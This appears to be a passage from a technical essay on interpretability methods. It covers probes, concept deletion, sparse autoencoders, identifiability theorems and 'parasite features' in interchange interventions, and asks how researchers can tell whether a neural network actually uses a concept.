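Li and colleagues suggest a control, adapted from John Hewitt and Percy Liang (2019), that could help set the limit. The researcher replaces the part of the network that produces the hidden state with a random function, then tries to learn an equally simple map from that function's output to the same concept. If the attempt fails, the original network probably did part of the computation. By this standard, the eight-layer maps are too powerful, because they succeed on random networks.

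This seems to me the most practical proposal, but it has two weaknesses. The limit it sets will vary with the amount of training data and the method of searching for maps. The control may also reject a true claim, because if a network stores a concept in a complicated form, any map complex enough to find it may also succeed on a random network.

A penalty also needs a starting point, since neither M nor M\* is simpler in itself, just as neither "green" nor "grue" is. For a trained network, a natural starting point is the hidden state that the next layer takes as input. If that state holds B1 and B2 in separate units, only M\* needs recoding.

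Preferring simpler explanations may still leave several candidates. Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the sparsest circuits didn't single out one explanation, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different one.

### Testing the map on new inputs

The map in the proof would be useless on any input its maker had not listed. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting and suggest that generalisation should play a crucial role in deciding which maps to trust.

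Accuracy on ordinary held-out data is too weak a test. Their maps were accurate on held-out examples even for untrained networks. A map can generalise because it has learned the rule itself. The hidden state it receives still contains the whole input, so a flexible enough map can compare the pairs or find the repeated name. An untrained network has not learned the rule, so the rule must come from the map.

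Inputs that differ more from the training data make a better test, as the experiment with new names showed. But a map may fail this test because its training data was too narrow, even if the network handles new names with the same mechanism as old ones. To make a failure informative, researchers should check that the same procedure succeeds on a network known to use the concept, such as one built by hand.

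The tester also has to choose how new the inputs should be. New names, new sentence structures and new languages are progressively harder, and a map might work for new names but fail for new sentence structures. The natural choice is the range of inputs over which somebody claims that the network uses the concept. If the claim is only about English sentences with two names, failure in French would not matter.

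### Conditions on the concept

Li and colleagues' definition of a world model requires both the map from the hidden state to the concept and the map from the world to the concept to be simple. If nobody can describe the world mathematically, they suggest that the second map should at least be something a person could understand, such as a reader's judgement that a review is favourable. Restricting the second map rules out concepts invented to fit a network's activations.

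They add three conditions to exclude trivial successes:

- **Learned:** no comparably simple map gets the concept directly from the input.
- **Emergent:** no comparably simple map gets it from the output.
- **Causal:** the concept determines at least some aspect of the output.

The first is needed because simple statistics about which words occur together already contain rough linear models of gender and of which capital belongs to which country. If a linear probe finds geography in a language model, the geography may already have been in the data. Li and colleagues say that more work is needed to show that models learn it.

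These conditions are sometimes too strict, though, as tests of whether a network uses a concept. A network that classifies reviews as favourable or unfavourable may well use the concept of a favourable review, but it fails the second condition because its output reveals the concept. Li and colleagues exclude such cases because they are uninteresting, not because the network lacks the concept.

The causal condition is a weak test unless the map is limited. Li and colleagues cite the unit that tracked sentiment in Radford and colleagues' network. The network produced negative reviews when the unit's value was fixed at 0 and positive ones when it was fixed at 1. This is convincing because the experimenters changed a single unit and recoded nothing. The maps that fitted untrained networks also produced the predicted changes in output, but only because a trained map determined the values written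 into the network.

If only linear maps count as simple, Li and colleagues' definition does favour M over M\* in the three-unit network. Their map has to give the concept's value directly, but M\* fitted that network only because someone sorted the values of B1 − B2 into "zero" and "not zero" after the rotation. No linear function of B1 and B2 equals D2, so the layer contains M's variables but not those of M\*.

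The conclusion would be the opposite for a network whose hidden layer stores only D1 and D2. A sceptic could then say that this layer has no linear variable for "the second pair is the same", and that would be true of the network however it was described.

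## What identical behaviour fixes inside a model

A different network could give the same answers to the puzzle but have a linear variable for the second pair in its hidden layer, so the answers alone don't determine which kind of network we have. Outputs constrain some parts of a model much more tightly, most clearly the last step of a language model.

### The last step of a language model

A language model gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next in a text. Its final layer turns the text into a list of numbers, the context vector, and the model also stores a vector for each word. To score a word, the model multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. It then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so that the probabilities sum to 1.

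Suppose the context vector is (1, 2) and the vector for some word is (3, 1). The score is 1·3 + 2·1 = 5. Multiplying every context vector by the matrix A = diag(2, 1/2) doubles the first entry and halves the second. Multiplying every word vector by the inverse transpose of A halves the first entry and doubles the second. The context vector becomes (2, 1), the word vector becomes (1.5, 2), and the score is still 2·1.5 + 1·2 = 5. Scores stay the same for every text and every word, whichever invertible matrix we use, so nobody could tell the two versions apart by their outputs.

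Anything we could compute as a weighted sum of the context vector's entries, we can still compute after this change by adjusting the weights. For example, a probe with weights (1, −1) gives −1 on the old vector (1, 2). A probe with weights (0.5, −2) also gives −1 on the new vector (2, 1), and it matches the old probe on every other text too.

The change preserves neither angles nor lengths. The context vectors (1, 2) and (2, −1) are at right angles and have the same length, about 2.24. After the change they are (2, 1) and (4, −0.5), which are about 34° apart, and the second is almost twice as long as the first. So a researcher who argues that two concepts are unrelated because their directions are perpendicular is relying on a property that the model's outputs do not determine.

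### Working back from the probabilities

Geoffrey Roeder and colleagues proved in 2021 that, under certain conditions, if two models give the same probabilities, their context vectors are related by a linear transformation. The proof works backwards from the probabilities, using one word as a reference. The logarithm of the ratio of another word's probability to the reference word's equals the dot product of the context vector and the difference between the two word vectors.

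Suppose that, after some text, these logarithms are 5 and 1 for two words. In a model where the differences are (3, 1) and (1, 0), the context vector (a, b) must satisfy 3a + b = 5 and a = 1, so it is (1, 2). In a model where they are (1.5, 2) and (0.5, 0), the equations are 1.5a + 2b = 5 and 0.5a = 1, so the vector is (2, 1). The two context vectors satisfy linear equations with the same right-hand sides, so a single matrix converts one model's context vectors into the other's for every text.

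If the last step has this form and the probabilities stay the same, the context vector can only be recoded linearly. This gives us a reason to allow only some translations, which the comparison with thermometers could not provide.

The proof requires that vectors in both models have the same number of entries, and that the texts and words vary enough to use every dimension of those vectors. The second condition is probably easy to meet. For example, GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, has about 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary and roughly a thousand entries in each vector.

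For a network that only solves the equality puzzle, however, the result fixes very little. With two possible outputs, there is only one difference between word vectors, so the last step depends on a single number, how strongly the network favours "yes". The network need not represent at that step whether the second pair matches.

### Linear properties that all or none of the models share

In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) remove both conditions. They separate the part of each vector that contributes to the scores from the part that doesn't. Two models have the same output probabilities if and only if an invertible linear map relates the parts that contribute; the other parts can differ in any way.

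For example, suppose context vectors have three entries, but all the word vectors have the same third entry. The third entry of the context vector then adds the same amount to every score and has no effect on the probabilities. In one model, that entry might record whether the text is a question, while in another it is noise. The first model's entry contains information about questions that the second's lacks, but that information fails Harding's criterion of use because the probabilities don't depend on it.

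Marconato and colleagues then ask which concepts models with identical behaviour must share. They describe a concept by a question added to the text. For example, after "All roads lead to Rome" and the question "What is the written language?", a good model should favour "English". The model represents the question linearly if multiplying its context vector for the text alone by a fixed matrix and adding a constant gives the relevant part of its context vector for the text and question together. A weighted sum of the text-only vector's entries can then give the answer.

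If this property involves only the parts of the vectors that affect the probabilities, either all models with the same probabilities have it or none do. The same is true of some linear probes. Suppose a linear probe on the context vector after a text gives the same odds of "yes" as the model itself gives when the question "Is the text written in English?" follows the text. Then every other model with the same probabilities also has such a probe. This applies to separate networks as well as recodings of one network, however they compute their context vectors.

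Under the theorem, these concepts survive re-description because they can already be recovered from the outputs. As in the worked example, anyone who knows the word vectors can recover the relevant part of the context vector from the log probabilities, using only weighted sums. A table listing those values for every text would support the same probes. Li and colleagues would not count such a concept as part of an emergent world model, because a simple map recovers it from the output.

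Some regularities in real models go beyond what the outputs require. The difference between the vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is often parallel to the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest". Equal probabilities guarantee this parallelism only for the parts of the vectors that affect the scores, yet researchers also see it in plots of whole vectors. Marconato and colleagues suggest that these models may happen to use every dimension, or that their architecture or training tends to produce such regularities.

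### Earlier layers and near matches

The theorem covers only the final context vector, not the steps that produce it. Two networks can compute the same vector in different ways, much as networks trained on modular addition (adding hours on a clock face) can reach the same answers by different mechanisms. A concept that one network uses partway through its computation therefore need not appear anywhere in the other.

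The theorem also requires two models to agree exactly on the probability of every word after every text, which separately trained models never do. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved that near matches guarantee much less. Two models can be arbitrarily close in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions, even though no linear map relates their context vectors.

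A small version of their construction needs only four words. The context vector depends on which word should come next:

| Next word | Context vector, first model | Context vector, second model |
|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| dog | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| car | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| bus | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |

In both models, each word's own vector points in the same direction as its context vector but is ten times as long. Both give the right word a probability of 99.99%, and their predictions differ only for very unlikely words. When "cat" should come next, the first model gives "dog" a chance of about 1 in 22,000 and "car" about 1 in 485 million, while the second model swaps these two chances. Making the word vectors longer shrinks the difference further without changing the context vectors.

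In the first model, a straight line separates the animals from the vehicles. In the second, no line can, because the animals are at opposite ends of one axis and the vehicles at opposite ends of the other. A linear probe fails to read B2 from D1 and D2 for the same reason. So two models can behave almost identically even though "animal" is a linear feature of only one.

Nielsen and colleagues also found substantial differences between the representations of trained image classifiers that performed about equally well. They then defined another distance between output distributions, and models that are close by this distance must have similar representations. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks tended to be closer to each other by it.

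### Two agents, one prediction

These results depend on the form of a language model's last step. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider probabilistic models in general and present their work as a response to the kind of indeterminacy Quine described.

Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two things they can observe, X1 and X2. Each explains these predictions with their own hidden variable. Once the value of that variable is known, X1 must give no further information about X2, a condition Wentworth and Lorell call mediation. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be certain that her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever variable he has chosen.

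She can be certain if and only if her variable also satisfies redundancy, which means that X1 and X2 each determine its value on their own. A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent.

In the proof, Bob can use either X1 or X2 as his hidden variable, because each trivially satisfies mediation. If Alice's variable is a function of every variable Bob might choose, it must be a function of X1 alone and also of X2 alone, which is redundancy. Conversely, if X1 and X2 each determine Alice's variable, its value is something they share. Bob's variable accounts for everything they share, so it determines hers.

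Wentworth and Lorell's main example is a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips it in two batches of 1,000. The bias satisfies mediation exactly, because the two batches are independent once we know it. The side that comes up more often satisfies redundancy approximately, because it is usually the same in both batches.

The majorities are likely to differ only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. The chance of that is about 0.06, and the uncertainty is then roughly one bit, as in a single fair flip. The average uncertainty about one batch's majority after seeing the other batch should therefore be about 0.06 bits, and a full calculation gives 0.058. By the theorem, any hidden variable that fully explains the connection between the batches leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

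Bob could describe the coin by its bias, by its odds, or by the complete record of one batch, and never mention "mostly heads". From any of these, Alice could still tell with very little uncertainty whether the coin comes up mostly heads. But if Bob uses the record of one batch, she can recover the bias only to within about 0.03.

For example, we can determine the temperature of a gas in equilibrium from any sizeable part of it, and distant parts are approximately independent once we know the temperature. A new theory that explains how the parts are related must therefore contain enough information to recover the temperature. This fits the history of physics, in which physicists kept temperature when they gave up the caloric theory of heat.

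The theorem doesn't apply to a lookup table, which has no hidden variable to explain the connection. It also guarantees only that Alice's variable is some function of Bob's, however complicated. For example, the record of 1,000 flips determines the majority but has no separate entry for it. The theorem also doesn't cover "the second pair is the same", because neither object in the pair determines on its own whether they match.

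### Models of the world in an agent's choices

Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour doesn't require internal representations of the world, because the world is its own best model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, reply with a theorem about agents that pursue goals. The goals can have up to n steps, and for each goal the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Let P be the true probability that a certain action leads from one state to another. Anyone who can observe the agent's choices for enough different goals can estimate P with an error of at most

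√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075 for goals with 101 steps and 0.024 for goals with 1,001.

The method gives the agent goals that it can achieve in either of two ways and records which one it attempts. For example, a robot might have to either repair a machine or find an engineer. If a competent robot goes looking for the engineer, the repair is probably not much more likely to succeed than the search. Many such choices narrow down the probabilities. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody could recover a useful model from the choices of an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action.

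The theorem assumes that the agent can see the complete state of its environment and doesn't choose at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) covers settings where these assumptions don't hold.

Since the world model is derived entirely from the agent's choices, two agents that always make the same choices yield the same world model, and no behaviour-equivalent re-description can remove it. A table that lists the agent's action for every goal and history would yield it too. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), the meaning of "world model" remains ambiguous, and even a policy (a rule for choosing actions) can be viewed as implicitly containing one. The theorem proves that the agent's behaviour contains the information. It does not show whether any hidden state carries that information,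 how the state encodes it, or whether the agent relies on it.

### When two interpretations count as the same

We have to compare mechanisms to tell a lookup table from an agent that plans. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a way to do this without first identifying either mechanism. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

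The test compares two networks. It first makes variants of each network, changing only parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task. It then checks whether a network's hidden states are more similar to those of its own variants than to those of the other network. Here, "similar" means that a linear map can approximately convert one set of states into the other. The score is 0 if a network's own variants are always closer, and 1 if they are closer only half the time.

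They tried the test on networks that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms by hand, four based on sorting the list and two based on counting, and made 100 networks for each. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate. Networks with the same algorithm scored high when compared with each other. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms.

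On the task of identifying the name that a sentence doesn't repeat, scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies, which found different circuits in the two families. However, two pairs of models from different families were unexpectedly similar, and Sun and Toneva could not say why.

Networks with almost the same behaviour can therefore have measurably different hidden states. But whether the test would distinguish M from M\* depends on how it compares their hidden states. The circuits differ under a linear comparison, because no linear map computes B2 from D1 and D2, but they would count as the same if any invertible map were allowed. Sun and Toneva acknowledge this extreme case, citing the theorem by Sutter and colleagues.

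Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, consider a network whose variables fall into separate blocks, each of which determines one concept. An experimenter sets a concept by setting its whole block. They prove that a translation preserves this arrangement, for every choice of concepts based on those blocks, if and only if it recodes each block separately and then at most moves variables to new positions. The experimenter must also keep track of where each block has moved.

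Their example of an unsafe translation is almost the same as the step from M to M\*. An intervention that used to set a fixed value now needs a new rule, as setting B1 to 0 does, and one of the original variables no longer has its own block.

Only eight of the 24 ways to recode M's two hidden bits are safe in this sense. These eight flip one bit, both or neither, and may also swap the two bits. But if we treat B1 and B2 as a single block, all 24 are safe, because each only changes how the block records which of the four cases has occurred.

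An unsafe translation can preserve the concept someone cares about. Suppose four bits are split into two blocks of two. One concept is whether the first two bits differ, and the other is whether the last two differ. A translation that flips both of the first two bits whenever the third is 1 mixes the blocks. But it preserves both concepts, because flipping two bits together doesn't change whether they differ, and the last two bits stay the same.

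### Concepts that only change notation

Suppose someone re-describes a language model without a variable for "the text is in English". If a linear probe on the final context vector can predict how the model would answer when asked whether the text is in English, and the probe reads only the part of the vector that affects the next-word probabilities, then leaving out the variable only changes the notation. Any model with the same last step and exactly the same probabilities has an equivalent probe, so the new description still contains the English direction, spread over several coordinates.

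For a natural latent, such as whether a coin comes up mostly heads, we can conclude only that any hidden variable that explains the same connection must contain the latent's information, though perhaps not in a convenient form. The probabilities we can infer from a competent agent's choices are the same for every agent that makes those choices, but they may not correspond to any hidden state.

The concept "the second pair is the same" (B2) is a different case. Translating a chip built from M into the terms of M\* only changes the notation, because we can translate back and B2 still has its own wire. But another network could give the same answers without a wire for B2 or any hidden state that determines it, so it may lack the concept. The same is true of carrying a digit in addition.

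## Which methods can show use, and which can show absence

Identical answers don't show whether a network has a state for the second pair or for a carried digit, so researchers have to look inside it. They can read its hidden states, delete information from them, break them down into features, or swap parts of them between runs. Each of these methods can find concepts that the network never uses and miss concepts that it does use.

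### Probes and their controls

A probe that labels parts of speech with 97% accuracy may have found them in the hidden state, or it may have recognised each word and memorised its usual label. To estimate how well a probe can do by memorising, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, randomly assigned each word one of the 45 part-of-speech tags, so "cat" might always count as a verb. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

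On ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags, a gap, or selectivity, of 26 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. This larger probe could memorise almost any labelling, so its success is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Cutting its hidden layer to ten units gave an accuracy of 97.2% on real parts of speech and raised the selectivity to 16.6 points.

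Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring the effort a probe needs as well as its accuracy. They imagine Alice sending Bob the labels for a set of hidden states that both can see. She sends a few labels in full, both train the same probe on those, and she uses its predictions to compress the rest. If the probe gives the correct label probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits.

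Suppose there are 1,000 states, each with one of two labels. If the probe gives every correct label a probability of 99% after seeing ten examples, each remaining label takes 0.0145 bits to encode, and the total is about 24 bits. If the probe can only guess until it has seen 500 examples, the total is about 507 bits, even though it ends up just as accurate.

On ELMo's lowest layer, Voita and Titov's probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real parts of speech (93.7%), but the random tags took 267,000 bits to send, compared with 163,000 for the real ones. On the next layer, the random tags took more than five times as many bits as the real ones.

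These controls assume that a probe's success on random tags is due to the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption because a random tag still depends on which word it belongs to, and hidden states usually identify the word. The paper's prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test in the paper had suggested the opposite.

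Researchers still adapt such controls to new problems. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work when patched into another run. Earlier states work more often, so a probe could do well from a state's position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position, and the real probes did better than these controls in all 50 cases.

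Even with good controls, a probe can't show that the network uses a concept. A linear probe can also miss a concept that the hidden state encodes non-linearly, which is how D1 and D2 encode B2.

### Deleting a concept

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether a model uses a property by deleting the property from a hidden state, then running the rest of the model from the edited state to see whether its behaviour changed. They deleted the property with iterative nullspace projection. In this procedure, they trained a linear probe for the property, removed the directions that the probe read, and repeated both steps on what was left until no probe did appreciably better than always guessing the most common label.

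They applied it to the last hidden layer of BERT, which had to predict words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. BERT's accuracy was about 94% before any removal.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | BERT's accuracy after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation between words | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
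| Part of speech (12 classes) | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

The result for parts of speech is good evidence of use, because removing part-of-speech information did far more damage than removing random directions. Losing a correlated property could have caused the damage, so Elazar and colleagues also gave the model back each word's part of speech and retrained its output layer. Accuracy rose to 97.3%, although the retraining itself probably helped.

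They also conclude that grammatical relations matter, but the evidence for that is much weaker. BERT's hidden state has only 768 dimensions, so removing 738 of them at random did nearly as much damage as the targeted removal.

A probe could read the start of a phrase fairly well, yet removing this information did not harm BERT's word predictions. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in an earlier layer and no longer need them in the last one. The inputs also made a difference. In this experiment, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When they hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing information about phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. The effect is small, but it is a reason not to conclude that BERT never uses phrase boundaries.

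LEACE, which Nora Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, replaces the repeated training with a formula for the smallest change that prevents any linear probe from detecting the concept. Both methods remove only what a linear probe can read. Suppose a hidden layer stores D1 and D2, and the next layer compares them to answer whether the second pair matches. The average hidden state is the same whether or not the pair matches, so LEACE would change nothing. The network would still answer perfectly, and someone who assumed LEACE had removed the concept would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use it.

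Elazar and colleagues say that if a probe does no better than chance, the model can't be using the information. This holds only if the probe can compute whatever the rest of the model can compute.

Many researchers use an easier test that deletes only the single direction a probe found. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, showed that this usually deletes very little. A new probe trained after the deletion was still 100% accurate in one small network that tracked how deeply brackets were nested. In another, which tracked whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even (the parity), probe accuracy was 98.7% before the deletion and 98.8% after.

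Jiang explains this with a hidden state that stores the same value y twice, as (y, y). If the probe reads the first copy, the deletion leaves (0, y). A network that relies on the first copy will fail and one that relies on the second will work as before, but in both cases the state still contains y.

Deleting a whole subspace reversed the apparent result for two of Jiang's three tasks. Deleting one direction had removed at most 4.9% of the networks' accuracy above chance. Deleting directions repeatedly removed between 78% and 98% of it in nine of ten combinations of task and network. Deleting random subspaces of the same size removed at most 3.9%.

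In the remaining combination, one of the four training runs gives a reason to be cautious about negative results. After Jiang deleted 23 directions from the network's final layer, a new linear probe for parity scored 51.4%, where guessing would score 50%. But the network still reported parity, which was its task, as well as before, so the information had presumably survived in a form that a linear probe couldn't read.

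Unchanged behaviour after a thorough deletion at one layer therefore shows only that, on the inputs tested, the later layers didn't need any linearly readable trace of the property from that layer.

### Features missing from a dictionary

To use a probe or a deletion, a researcher has to choose a concept first. Sparse autoencoders instead produce a list of candidate features from the hidden states alone. The tool approximates each hidden state h as a weighted sum of directions from a learned dictionary,

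h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

and training penalises both errors in the approximation and large or numerous weights, so only a few features are active at a time. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate a feature and try to say what it stands for. To show that the network uses the feature, they still have to change it and see whether the output changes in the expected way.

A missing feature is weak evidence that the network lacks the concept, because the sparsity penalty can keep a concept out of the dictionary even if the network has a unit devoted to it. If a hidden layer has one unit for B1 and another for B2, the features (1, 0) and (0, 1) can reproduce all four possible states, but the state (1, 1) requires both features. If the dictionary has room for a third feature along (1, 1), that feature can reproduce the state alone, with a smaller penalty. The (0, 1) feature is then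 active only when the second pair matches and the first doesn't, so no feature is active exactly when the second pair matches.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), lists related problems with sparse autoencoders. Some features never activate, some duplicate others, and some split a concept or absorb part of it. Retraining the same autoencoder from a different random start can also change its features. A concept that has no single feature in one autoencoder may therefore have one after retraining, or may be represented by a combination of features in the original.

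### Learning where to make the swap

Interchange interventions test use more directly because they compare a network with a definite algorithm. Researchers usually have to learn where to make the swap, and the standard method for this is distributed alignment search. The carry in two-digit addition is a convenient example. The algorithm adds the ones digits, sets a carry variable to 1 if the sum exceeds 9, and adds the carry to the tens digits. The search then goes as follows:

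1. Choose a layer and a position in the text, such as the last token of the sum.
2. Collect pairs of inputs and work out what the algorithm would answer after each swap. If the base is 27 + 64 and the source is 18 + 11, the base gets a carry of 0, so its answer should fall from 91 to 81.
3. Start with a random rotation of the hidden state, and choose one or more of the new coordinates to stand for the carry.
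4. Run the network on both inputs, rotate both hidden states, copy the chosen coordinates from the source to the base, rotate back, and let the base run finish.
5. Compare the output with the algorithm's answer, and adjust the rotation by gradient descent to reduce the error. The network's own weights stay fixed.
6. After many repetitions, measure the interchange intervention accuracy on new pairs.

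With a single coordinate, step 4 amounts to

new state = base + [v · (source − base)] v,

where v is the learned direction, with length 1. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, trained their maps for the carry on 34,400 pairs, went through the set 20 times, and tested the result on 1,000 new pairs.

The method's weakness is that training selects any direction that scores highly, whether or not the network uses it to represent the concept.

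### Dormant directions

Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues (2024) argued that such a search can succeed for the wrong reason. A network with one input, x, and three hidden units is enough to show how:

- h1 = x
- h2 = 0
- h3 = x
- output = 2·h2 + h3

The network just copies x to the output through h3. Nothing depends on h1, and h2 is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but never varies on real inputs.

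With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, the hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). They differ by 4 in h1, so a swap along the direction halfway between h1 and h2 adds 2 to each of those units in the base state. The result is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5, exactly as if x had changed to 5. The same holds for any two inputs, so the swap gets a perfect score without changing h3, the only unit that affects the output in ordinary use.

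According to Sutter and colleagues, Makelov and colleagues call such interventions unfaithful because they rely on the network's null space, the directions in which a change does not affect the output. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues (2024) replied that a genuine representation can lie partly in the null space. For example, suppose a network stores x in each of two units, and its output depends only on the first. As x changes, the state moves along (1, 1), so swapping along (1, 1) is the natural way to change x, even though the change to the second unit does not affect the output.

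Wu and colleagues seem right that relying on the null space isn't a fault in itself. But the two examples also differ in whether an input can produce the state in question. In the two-unit network, a swap from 1 to 5 gives the state (5, 5), which the network also produces when x is 5. In the other network, no input produces the state (3, 2, 1). Satchel Grant and colleagues (2025) draw a similar distinction between harmless interventions and ones that push a network into states that activate hidden pathways.

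This illusion is a limited problem for deciding whether a network uses a concept at all. The three-unit network does use x, and the swap only gives the wrong location for it. A more serious error would be to conclude that a network uses a concept that has no role in its computation.

### The inert gender neuron

Sutter and colleagues begin with a thought experiment of this kind. They imagine a language model that correctly writes "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. They then imagine an exact copy with one added neuron, whose value is −1 if the subject is masculine and +1 if it is feminine. The new neuron has no outgoing connections, so the copy gives the same output as the original on every input.

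The neuron carries information about gender, but the model doesn't use that information. A simple map can nevertheless make gender appear to control whether the verb is singular or plural. Let g be the value of the neuron, and let n be the model's value for grammatical number, which is −1 for singular and +1 for plural. The model writes "are" if n is positive. Now recode the state with the invertible linear map

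u = g, w = n − g.

For "The man next to the counter", g and n are both −1, so u is −1 and w is 0. For "The woman next to the counter", u is 1. If the experimenter copies the woman's u into the man's run, the pair (u, w) becomes (1, 0). Translating back gives g = u = 1 and n = w + u = 1, so the model writes "are". The experimenter changed only the coordinate for gender, but translating back changed the number too.

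Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature, and they define it in terms of two kinds of direction:

- **Discriminative direction:** a direction along which all inputs with some property lie above a positive threshold, and all inputs without it lie below the corresponding negative threshold. In the example, this is g.
- **Steering direction:** a direction along which pushing a state past a positive threshold gives one kind of output, and pushing it past the corresponding negative threshold gives the other. In the example, this is n.

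A map finds a parasite feature if it uses a discriminative direction to move states along a steering direction when the two directions are causally independent in the model. The paper doesn't define independence formally, but it gives two conditions that together should usually be enough for it. The first is that the directions concern unrelated features of the training data, such as gender and verb number. The second is that moving along the discriminative direction doesn't shift the boundary between outputs.

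Their main theorem gives the conditions under which a linear map can make such a connection. The map has to amplify the difference between the two classes enough to push a state across the steering boundary, without amplifying small differences within a class enough to do the same. Suppose g varies between 0.9 and 1.1 for feminine subjects and between −1.1 and −0.9 for masculine ones, n is always −1, and the steering thresholds are at −0.1 and 0.1. Swapping between the classes changes g by at least 1.8, and n has to rise by 1.1 to reach the upper threshold, so the amplification must be more than about 0.6. Swapping within a class changes g by at most 0.2, and n must rise by less than 0.9 to stay below the lower threshold, so any amplification above that minimum and below 4.5 works.

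A rotation can't amplify differences between values, so the values must be further apart. In the original example, swapping along the direction halfway between g and n would raise n only from −1 to 0. If the gender neuron took the values −3 and 3, the same swap would raise n to 2, and the model would write "are". Sutter and colleagues prove a version of the theorem for rotations, under stricter conditions of this sort.

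One could object that this example is easy to catch, because an algorithm in which gender determines the verb would write "are" after "The woman", while the model writes "is" unless someone intervenes. The theorem doesn't answer this objection. Its proof shows that swaps within a class leave the output unchanged, but that output matches the algorithm's only if the network already gave the algorithm's answers. The objection doesn't apply to addition, where the model gives the algorithm's answers without any intervention.

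### Verbs, sums and reviews

Sutter and colleagues used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations to look for parasite features in real models. Each map rotates the whole hidden state and then applies an invertible linear map to two of the new coordinates.

The verb experiment used maps trained to make the model produce plural verbs after feminine subjects and singular verbs after masculine ones, although all the subjects were singular. In Pythia-1B, the main model, the more flexible maps had strong effects and rotations had weaker ones. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best flexible map raised the odds of the verb form that matched the gender rule about 17-fold, and the best rotation raised them about 8-fold. In GPT-2 Medium, both kinds of map reached about 12-fold. Even an ordinary rotation along one direction can therefore create a fairly strong effect that makes no grammatical sense.

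The addition experiment used Llama-3.1-8B, which answers 99.1% of two-digit sums correctly. In a benchmark, Aaron Mueller and colleagues (2025) had proposed the carry as a variable that a model might use. Searching with rotations didn't find the carry in Llama. Searching with the more flexible map did, but this may not show that the map is a better tool.

In the real algorithm, removing a carry lowers the answer by 10. Sutter and colleagues then trained maps under which it would instead lower the answer by 1, by 2, and so on up to 9. Each map worked at least 96.6% of the time. With the map for 3, for example, removing the carry from 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 88. No sensible method of addition does this, so the success of the map for 10 is poor evidence that Llama carries the one in the usual way.

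They also gave Llama one-sentence reviews, such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding", and asked for the overall sentiment. The adjectives should determine the answer, but a learned map made the review's topic, food or entertainment, steer the model towards "negative" or "positive". On nouns and adjectives that weren't in its training data, the map multiplied the odds of the target answer over the other by about 37, so testing on new words didn't expose the parasite.

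### Checking for parasites

The absurd alternatives are a useful check because if a method can make a variable control almost anything, its success with the expected effect is much weaker evidence. Sutter and colleagues used two other checks.

One method is to examine the space around the feature by moving hidden states to points all over the two-dimensional plane that the map had found and recording how the output changes at each point. For genuine subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B, ordinary singular and plural inputs already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs. For both parasites, the inputs separated along one diagonal and the outputs changed along the other. Ordinary inputs lay together in a neutral region between the two kinds of output, so their differences in gender or carry affected the answer only after an intervention.

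The other check is to delete the two-dimensional plane for the carry. This reduced Llama's accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at 99.12% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.13 points. So intervening on the plane could control Llama's answer, but Llama hardly needed the plane to add.

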